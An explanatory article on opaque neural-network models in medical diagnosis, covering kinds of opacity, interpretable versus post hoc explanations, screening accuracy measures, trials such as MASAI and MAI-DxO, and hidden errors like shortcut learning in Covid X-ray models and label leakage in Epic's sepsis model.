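# Black-box models in medical diagnosis: accuracy, the cost of explanation, and what regulators require

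## What is a black-box model, and what would explaining it mean?

A black-box model, or opaque model, is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its maker keeps it secret. In medicine the term mostly refers to neural networks, which are programs that learn from many examples how to turn an X-ray, a scan or a patient's record into a diagnosis or a risk score. Some of the most accurate diagnostic models are black boxes. People have long disagreed about whether doctors should use them without knowing how they reach their results, and researchers in a field called explainable AI are trying to make them understandable.

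In an invented case from breast screening, a 56-year-old woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist finds nothing suspicious. A neural network gives the same image a cancer score of 91 out of 100 but no reason for it. The hospital treats any score above 80 as high risk. The radiologist can look again, but that may not show whether the score is right. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found between two screening rounds. Even in hindsight, they could find no sign of cancer in 82 of the 119 cases. A woman can therefore have cancer when the radiologist is right that the image shows nothing a person could see.

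Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted such disagreements in the German screening programme. They studied a system that shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged an examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, fewer than half. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 204 had cancer.

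A Swedish trial used an AI score to pick women for an extra MRI scan after a normal mammogram. According to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, the tool rated 4,555 of 59,810 such women as high risk, and 1,315 of them joined the randomised part of the trial. The researchers then counted late detections over 27 months, meaning cancers that appeared between screenings, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres, or cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, gives the rates as 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra scan and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Even so, most high scores were not cancers. When Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, reported what the extra scans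 had found, 36 of the 559 women scanned had a cancer diagnosis. The score clearly picks up something that radiologists miss, yet a woman with a high score is still far more likely to be healthy than ill. It is easy to see why she, or her doctor, would want to know what lies behind the number. (The Swedish tool remains a research instrument without approval for clinical use, and longer follow-up will have to show whether earlier detection saves lives.)

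### Why nobody can say where the 91 came from

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses sociologist Jenna Burrell's division of opacity into three sources. The first is secrecy, since the company that sells the network may decline to reveal its code or data. The second is the user's lack of training, since a radiologist may not understand something an engineer could follow. The third is the complexity of the model itself, which even an engineer cannot follow. A court order can end secrecy and teaching can make up for missing training, but neither reduces complexity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data the system processes, from the opacity of neural networks, which also affects experts. A model that experts can understand but untrained people cannot is therefore not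 a black box in the strict sense.

A model can be opaque because of its complexity even when nothing about it is hidden. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that in a mathematical sense neural networks are fully transparent. Anyone with the file can print every number in it and repeat every multiplication, but the numbers have no readable meaning in terms of the thing being modeled. If the hospital obtained the complete network behind the score of 91, it would have millions of these numbers, called parameters, with none labeled as standing for dense tissue or an irregular edge.

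*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in such a network. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters. Learning is so sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples, that nobody can predict the finished model from them. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, because the model has more parameters than a person can hold in mind. In the mammogram example, experts cannot say how the network came to treat a certain texture as dangerous (training opacity) or why this image scored 91 (inference opacity).

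Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "learning opacity" and "prediction opacity" for much the same pair. It notes that the sources of learning opacity have received far less analysis than those of prediction opacity, although understanding them would help developers debug their models. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds "update opacity", which arises when a model changes and its users cannot tell how the new version differs from the old. The woman's mammogram might score 91 in March and 74 in April, after an update, even though the image is the same. A radiologist who had learned when to trust the March version would have to learn when to trust the new one.

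### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that a person can trace the computation behind each output. A hospital could, for instance, add two points for age over 60, three for a visible mass and one for dense tissue, and recall every woman with four points or more. Hildt's examples include linear and logistic regression (which weigh factors and add them up), decision trees and systems of rules. But models of these types aren't always interpretable: a person can follow a decision tree with ten branches, but probably not one with ten thousand. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, recall that the rules in the "expert systems" of the 1970s, though written by people, grew so complex that users could not easily understand them.

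The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For a mammogram, this is often a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on the score. Such methods only approximate the model, sometimes poorly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. A heat map can be clear and medically plausible but unfaithful, and a radiologist looking at it has no direct way to tell.

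Writers on the subject use "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely, and Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms. The distinction matters in practice because every post hoc explanation has to be validated separately from the model it describes. An interpretable model's computation is its explanation, so there is little doubt that the explanation is faithful.

### Reasons for one patient, or an account of the model

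Explanations also differ in scope. A per-decision explanation, which the technical literature calls local, gives reasons for one output about one patient. A general explanation describes the model as a whole, a category that includes what the literature calls global explanations.

For the woman with the score of 91, a per-decision explanation might be that a patch of tissue in the upper outer part of her left breast raised the score most, and that the score would have been 38 if the patch had looked like its surroundings. A general explanation would describe the network without mentioning her. It might state that the network estimates the chance that a normal-looking mammogram conceals a cancer, and that breast density and differences between the two breasts weigh heavily in its scores. It might also state that the developers trained the network on 200,000 images from four hospitals, that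 it flags 80 of every 100 cancers at the hospital's threshold, and that nobody has tested it on women with breast implants.

Real tools sometimes offer something in between. The region marked in each German alert gave a limited explanation of that decision, since it showed which area was suspicious but not what made it suspicious. The Swedish tool combines three models, which assess the woman's underlying risk, the chance that her tissue is masking a tumour, and suspicious signs in the image. This is a general explanation of how the tool works. Salim and colleagues also list the three models' scores for each of the 36 cancers, which comes closer to explaining individual results, because a doctor could learn that possible masking, rather than a suspicious spot, had raised one woman's score.

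Whether an explanation covers a single decision is independent of whether it is post hoc, although Beaudouin and colleagues equate the two in passing. The points system above gives reasons for a single patient without a second method to explain it. Hatherley and colleagues describe post hoc methods that cover a whole model, such as charts of how its predictions change on average as one factor varies.

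General explanations vary widely in depth. Beaudouin and colleagues place the release of source code and training data at one extreme, which would suit a lawsuit over an accident but may tell most other people little. A plain overview of how the system works is at the other extreme. Between them is the model card, a common format in medical AI that summarises a model's purpose, data, tested performance and limits. (US health-software rules call the entries "source attributes".) Hatherley and colleagues want clinicians to know much the same things, including the "edge cases" in which a system is known to fail. They also favour "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its intended users.

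### How often the model is right

Much of any model card consists of performance figures. The invented counts below show how one network performed at two hospitals. Its developers trained it at the first and tested it there on patients they had kept out of the training data. The second hospital had supplied no training data.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, women with cancer | 64 | 16 | 80 | Sensitivity 80% |
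| First hospital, women without cancer | 496 | 9,424 | 9,920 | Specificity 95% |
| Second hospital, women with cancer | 52 | 28 | 80 | Sensitivity 65% |
| Second hospital, women without cancer | 992 | 8,928 | 9,920 | Specificity 90% |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Both are needed because a program that cleared everybody would be correct for 99.2% of the women at the first hospital but would find no cancer. Most flags in the table are false alarms, even though both percentages are high, because few of the women have cancer. The first hospital has 80 cancers among 10,000 women, and only 64 of its 560 flags, or about one in nine, are cancers.

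Both measures depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a system that scored mammograms from 1 to 10. When only a 10 counted as a flag, it flagged 92.7% of the cancers found at screening, 40.0% of those diagnosed between screenings, and 9.1% of the examinations with a negative outcome. Lowering the threshold to 9 would have raised all three figures, catching more cancers but also causing more false alarms.

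The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first hospital's women form 793,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy woman. If the sick woman has the higher score in 714,240 of them, and no pair is tied, the AUC is 0.90. The AUC is convenient for comparing models, but a hospital cannot work out from it alone how many women it will recall.

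The lower half of the table shows an external validation, a test on patients from places or times that the training data did not cover. At the second hospital, the network finds fewer cancers and raises twice as many false alarms, perhaps because that hospital uses different X-ray machines. A model card that gave only the first hospital's results, though accurate, would mislead staff at the second hospital about how well the network works there.

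Readers also need to check whose performance published figures measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported results are for radiologists working with an AI system, while the Norwegian figures are for a system alone.

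### Who wants an explanation, and for what

What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The engineers need a detailed record of everything the system computed. The driver, for whom that record would be useless, needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

The developer of the mammogram network, like the engineers, wants to find and fix faults, so training opacity is a daily nuisance. A regulator must decide whether the product may go on the market, so it wants evidence that the product is safe and does what its maker claims. The hospital wants to know whether the network will work on its own patients and machines, so an external validation may be more useful to it than any heat map.

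A clinician assesses one patient at a time and has little time for each. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that the system rated highly suspicious. Hatherley and colleagues cite three worries that the philosopher Maya Krishnan identifies for a doctor faced with an opaque output. The doctor may have no justification for accepting it, may be unable to detect that bias or a spurious pattern has corrupted it, and may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. The third worry applies most clearly to the radiologist who saw nothing on a mammogram that scored 91. As Hildt describes it, a doctor in this position can only choose whether to rely on the system.

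The patient may want to know why she is having another scan after a normal result, what the scan is likely to find, and whether she can reasonably refuse it. Answering these questions requires both reasons about her own image and facts that only a general account can supply, such as how often a score like hers turns out to mean cancer.

Explanations for all these people take money, computing and staff time, and sometimes reduce accuracy, so it isn't practical to demand every kind at once. That leaves three questions. When is an opaque model worth using? What must be given up to provide an explanation, and what does it achieve for the person who receives it? How do regulators weigh those sacrifices against the benefits, and will they accept a general account of a model in place of reasons for each decision?

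## Why might some diagnoses need a model that nobody can fully explain?

Some diagnoses may need an opaque model because it can use patterns in the data that medicine has no name for. Radiologists describe a mammogram in a limited vocabulary of masses, calcium deposits and distorted tissue, but the network that scores it receives millions of pixels. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that only patterns of pixels have meaning, not single pixels. An electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, presents the same problem. Twelve channels sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds give 60,000 numbers, and a neural network can use any pattern in them that helps to separate sick people from healthy ones.

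### Why a short explanation may not exist

A short, faithful explanation is possible when a diagnosis depends on a few patterns that someone can name, but it may be impossible when thousands of patterns each contribute a little. Suppose that 2,000 independent features of a mammogram each differ between women with cancer and women without it by one-twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual spread among women). A model using one feature would have an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than chance. The AUC would rise to 0.54 with ten features, 0.64 with a hundred, and 0.94 with all 2,000. (For bell-shaped features the AUC is Φ(0.05 × √(n/2)), where n is the number of features and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) An explanation that listed the ten most important features would leave out nearly everything that made the model accurate, while a faithful list of all 2,000 would be too long for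 any radiologist to use.

Interactions between features make a model even harder to explain. A bright speck might raise the score in fatty tissue and lower it in dense tissue, so no single weight would describe the speck's effect. Two thousand features form almost two million pairs, and a network can also combine features in groups of three or four.

But real features overlap. If 1,500 of the 2,000 were faint signs of dense tissue, "dense tissue" would be a short and fairly faithful summary of most of the model. Whether such a summary exists depends on the disease and the data, and can't be determined from the size of the network alone.

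Medical records can be hard to interpret as a whole even when each entry is clear. Cinà and colleagues note that an entry such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that it drove a prediction may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible. But Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes models that predict kidney failure from so many predictors in patients' records that people struggle to make a reliable estimate themselves.

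### London's argument from medical practice

A doctor might refuse to act on an output that comes without reasons, even if no short explanation exists. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such a refusal can be a mistake. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found that London was repeatedly treated as the main representative of one side. They found no consensus among the papers, and no trend towards one over time.

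London starts from the expectation that experts can justify their advice. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces in it. Doctors can rarely explain their advice as well, because they are often unsure what causes a disease or how a treatment works, and theories that look sound in the laboratory frequently fail in patients. London cites an estimate that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

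Doctors have long accepted treatments that they could not explain, because patients got better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although it is still uncertain why it works. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers who add the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery to the list.

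Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London infers that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation of why something should work.

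A hospital that chooses an easily understood model over a more accurate one will miss more disease or send more healthy people for tests. If 800 of every 100,000 women screened have cancer, each percentage point of lost sensitivity means eight more missed cancers. London holds that nobody should accept such losses without good evidence that patients gain something in return.

London also doubts that an interpretable model's reasons are as useful as they seem. They usually describe associations, which may not be causal. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance that a patient would return to hospital. A doctor can't tell from this what to do, and may be tempted to treat the association as a cause.

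London concludes that a doctor may rely on a model without knowing how it works, but only under certain conditions. Researchers should first compare the model with ordinary care in trials that measure results important to patients. Hospitals should use it only for the tasks on which researchers have validated it, and someone should keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. The argument also depends on the opaque model being more accurate than the alternatives.

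### Trust in a reliable process

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma take a position similar to London's. Grote calls both views "reliabilist", meaning that they base trust on a record of being right and do not require an understanding of the reasons. London looks mainly at outcomes, while Durán and Jongsma look at the process that produced and checked the model. They draw on philosophical work about computer simulations and set four conditions for trusting a model.

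For the mammogram network, developers might verify that the software does what they designed it to do and validate its scores against known diagnoses. They would also test its robustness, for example by checking whether a small change in brightness alters a score. Hospitals would record where earlier uses had succeeded and failed, and experts would judge the results against what they know about breast cancer. If the network met these conditions, a radiologist would have grounds for believing the score of 91 without knowing what produced it.

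Grote considers Durán and Jongsma's proposal promising but too vague to apply. They do not say how many tests are enough or how accurate a medical model must be. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor predecessor could qualify. A hospital would have to set the thresholds itself, and those would determine how much protection patients received.

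### Are doctors black boxes too?

A doctor's judgement can also be hard to explain. According to Grote, reading medical images depends on perceptual skills that clinicians develop over many years, and much of it happens without conscious inference. A radiologist who finds a shadow suspicious can usually give a reason, but it may be a rationalisation. Accepting the radiologist's impression while rejecting a better-tested network because it is opaque seems to be a double standard. The network is also easier to test, because researchers can run it on the same 10,000 images as often as they like, which would be impractical with a radiologist.

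Grote reports a reply by Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh that when a technical system malfunctions, the cause lies in people's design choices, and people need to examine the technical details to fix it. Software can also spread much faster than a doctor's habits, so a network's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that installs it, while a radiologist's affects those at one clinic. That is a good reason to hold the network to a higher standard, but the standard could be more testing rather than an explanation.

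Opacity can also change who is responsible for a misdiagnosis. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, imagine a well-tested model that mistakes Covid-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator is sent home. If the doctor understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway, the doctor deserves a good part of the blame. If the model was opaque, more of the blame may belong to the people who built and validated it.

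Blackman and Veerapen complain that many critics treat using an opaque model as if it meant letting the model decide alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but they don't think it applies to a model whose output a doctor weighs along with other evidence.

### What MASAI measured

The strongest evidence for that second kind of use comes from MASAI, the Swedish screening trial. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with an AI system that marked suspicious findings and scored each examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

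The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last screening. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

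The AI's clearer advantages were in detection and workload. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so saving their time could matter as much to a screening programme as detecting more cancers.

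The higher sensitivity came mostly from additional detected cancers. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers therefore seem to be ones that would otherwise have appeared after the study's follow-up, or perhaps never. The expert panel regards detecting them as a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. MASAI measured screening accuracy, not deaths, so its results don't show how many lives the earlier detection saves.

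MASAI supports London's argument with good evidence that a radiologist can work safely with a network that nobody fully understands. It is weaker evidence about unexplained scores, because radiologists could also examine the marks on the images, and no group in the trial saw the score alone.

### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO produced a much larger gap between machine and doctor, under much less realistic conditions. The company announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the accompanying paper appeared in *Science* on October 22. The test drew on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published, and on a second group of more ordinary cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

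| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or the AI system started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model acting as "gatekeeper" had the full case file and released a finding only when asked for it. If a requested test was not in the published case, the gatekeeper made up a result that fitted the rest of the case. Another language model graded the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a four or five counted as correct.

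The gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis, so the results it invented might have hinted at it. Nori and colleagues asked doctors to review 508 of its responses. The doctors flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none had given the diagnosis away. In-house doctors also agreed closely with the automatic grader, and in most of the few disagreements the grader had been too strict.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks consistency. The five roles reduced costs more than they raised accuracy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% by itself, at an estimated $7,850 per case in tests and visits. With the five roles it scored 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% in a more expensive configuration. Most of the diagnostic ability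 thus came from the underlying general-purpose model, which is a black box.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, whereas in practice such cases usually go to specialists or teams, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) observes. The doctors' score on the journal cases rose from 22% to 36% when they could consult references, so the test conditions affected their performance. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until that study is done, the results show only what the system can work out from a written case, not whether patients would do better.

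The case for MAI-DxO also differs from the case for the mammogram network. MAI-DxO uses findings that already have clinical names, such as a travel history or a blood count, so the argument from thousands of nameless features does not apply. But nobody can follow how the language model gets from those findings to a diagnosis. Its panel writes out a debate, but that text may not reflect the actual computation. A doctor can often check the diagnosis anyway. If the system suggests a fungal infection, the doctor can order the test that confirms it, and how the system reached the suggestion then matters less. There is no such test for the woman with a score of 91 if a second look and an extra scan show nothing.

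### Pills and X-ray machines

Cinà and colleagues think diagnostic models are more like radiography machines than drugs. A patient can take a pill without knowing how it works, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because hospitals want operators who can control the ways it fails. This is a strong argument for training users and telling them about known failures, but a weaker one for requiring an explanation of every output. A radiographer has to know that movement blurs an image, but doesn't need an explanation of each image.

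Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic, who argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to the decision, and can hold back if the patient belongs to a group that the drug trials barely covered. With an opaque model, the critic says, the doctor doesn't know which facts affected the model's output. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can make the same check by comparing the patient with the people in the training data. They are right, provided the developer has published a description of those people.

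Drug trial results also carry over to new settings more reliably than test results for diagnostic models. Grote notes that researchers often expect a drug's measured effect to hold in ordinary practice, whereas a model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, a model that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training could not grade many eye photographs from one hospital because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its data, and that a model with sensible-looking explanations can fail in a new place too. The problem in Thailand was noticeable without an explanation of the model. Explanations would be more useful where a model keeps producing plausible scores for bad reasons, a danger that Yoon and colleagues say validation alone may not reveal.

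Unlike a pill's formula, software changes after its trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* later reported that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The figures hardly differed for interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but a top score brings a second radiologist under MASAI's rules, so the update could change which women get one. The trial result does not automatically cover that change.

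Even a model that stays accurate may not help patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. For example, the German radiologists accepted fewer than half of the alerts they saw. The objection applies to approving a model on its test scores alone. London avoids it by asking for trials of the effect on patients, and Grote credits London for that.

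Cinà and colleagues also reject the idea that developers must choose between testing a model and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, and many drug trials fail. If developers can see that a model relies on something medically absurd, they can discard it before anyone pays for a trial. London's figure of nine failures in ten drugs can therefore also support the case for explanation, since it shows how wasteful it is to test things that nobody understands. This argument is compatible with London's claim that a well-tested opaque model may be better for patients than a less accurate transparent one, but it gives developers a reason to examine how their models work even when doctors can do without explanations.

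### What "indispensable" would require

A diagnosis needs an opaque model only if no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy, so showing that the opaque model beats doctors is not enough. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, and Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with generalist doctors and other AI systems built on opaque language models. Neither comparison included a serious interpretable alternative.

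A fair test would compare the black-box and interpretable models on the same patients, including some from hospitals that supplied no training data, and would put real effort into developing the interpretable model. Grote reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that deep networks are necessarily more accurate. Cinà and colleagues point to an interpretable stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms available. But one result in stroke prediction is weak evidence about mammograms, so researchers have to measure the difference in accuracy separately for each task.

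They would also have to decide what counts as close. Among 100,000 women of whom 800 have cancer, a model with 78% sensitivity would miss 16 more cancers than one with 80%. Those 16 women have a strong claim to the more sensitive model. But if following the less sensitive model's reasoning helped radiologists catch more than 16 additional cancers, radiologists using that model would find more cancers overall.

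Some designs fall between simple models and opaque networks. Grote discusses a mammography network by Alina Barnett and colleagues that incorporates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. He suspects that very simple models may not be feasible in medicine but thinks such blends have better prospects. If one of them matched the best opaque networks, mammography would no longer be an example of a diagnosis that needs a black box.

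Even if a diagnosis needed an opaque model, that would not justify secrecy about the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares four systems in Norwegian screening, three commercial and one that researchers trained on the programme's own data. Their AUCs were all between 0.921 and 0.928. Because these differences are so small, a hospital could choose the system whose maker discloses the most about its data and its failures, and lose almost no accuracy.

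## What errors can an opaque model hide?

An opaque model can hide any pattern that gives right answers in its test data and wrong ones when doctors act on it. Alex London's case for black boxes relies on careful testing, so errors that testing misses are the main problem with it. The best-known examples are five to thirty years old, but audits from 2025 and 2026 found similar faults in newer models.

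### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients.

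The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home patients who needed that care. Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had received intensive care too. Even external validation would have missed it if the other hospitals treated asthma patients the same way.

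The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because the networks were trained on the same data, but nobody found the rule inside them. The researchers knew how to repair it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. They still rejected the networks because there might be other dangerous patterns they could not see, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment. The networks never reached patients, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

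Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate interpretable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It produces a risk graph for each factor and for a few pairs of factors, then adds up the values. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The original researchers had not noticed the lung disease and chest pain effects, although some of their models were readable.

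### How a model learns a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and imbalances between patient groups among the sources.

Suppose developers want to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays and collect 1,000 images from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats mostly Covid patients, so 900 of its images come from people with the disease, compared with only 100 of hospital B's. Both hospitals mark the patient's left or right side with a small letter on each image, but their letters differ in style.

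Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors, without separating medical patterns from irrelevant ones. The style of the letter alone gives the right answer for 1,800 of the 2,000 images, or 90%. It is also easier to detect than faint cloudiness in the lungs, so the network learns to rely on it.

The developers then test the network on 400 new images, 200 from each hospital. The letters match the diagnosis as often as before, so the network gets about 360 right, again 90%. This figure accurately measures its performance on images from these two hospitals. But a network that had learned to recognise diseased lungs might also score 90%, so the developers could not tell from the test which kind of network they had. Testing ten thousand more images from the same hospitals would only make the figure more precise.

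If a third hospital uses hospital A's style of letter on every image, the network classifies all of that hospital's patients as having Covid. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the network is right 10% of the time.

### Covid-19 X-rays

The developers of several published Covid models took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative images from one US hospital. The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

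The external test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. To find it, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, which often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. They then checked the heat maps by swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of Covid rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

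Two simpler models, a small neural network and a logistic regression that used features from a larger network, lost about as much performance on the Spanish images. More careful data collection did not solve the problem either. Models trained on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, still performed worse on the first dataset.

External validation cannot expose shortcuts that work at both the old and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between Covid-positive and Covid-negative images in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help to predict Covid wherever the disease was more common in one sex. Some of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance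 came from real signs of Covid.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate positive from negative images. Sharpness alone or contrast alone was enough in COVIDx, an early open collection of Covid X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method doesn't require explaining the diagnostic model, but it finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

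### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, although the company kept the model's details secret.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there found an AUC of only 0.63 when they externally validated the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis.

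The new hospital only partly explained the lower figure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

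A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the model had learned to rely on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

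Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, which means that a model's inputs contain information about the answer. The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat the patient for sepsis. Even an accurate alert is of little use if it only reflects what the doctor already thinks. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says the team suspects that some of the data encode the clinicians' own suspicions.

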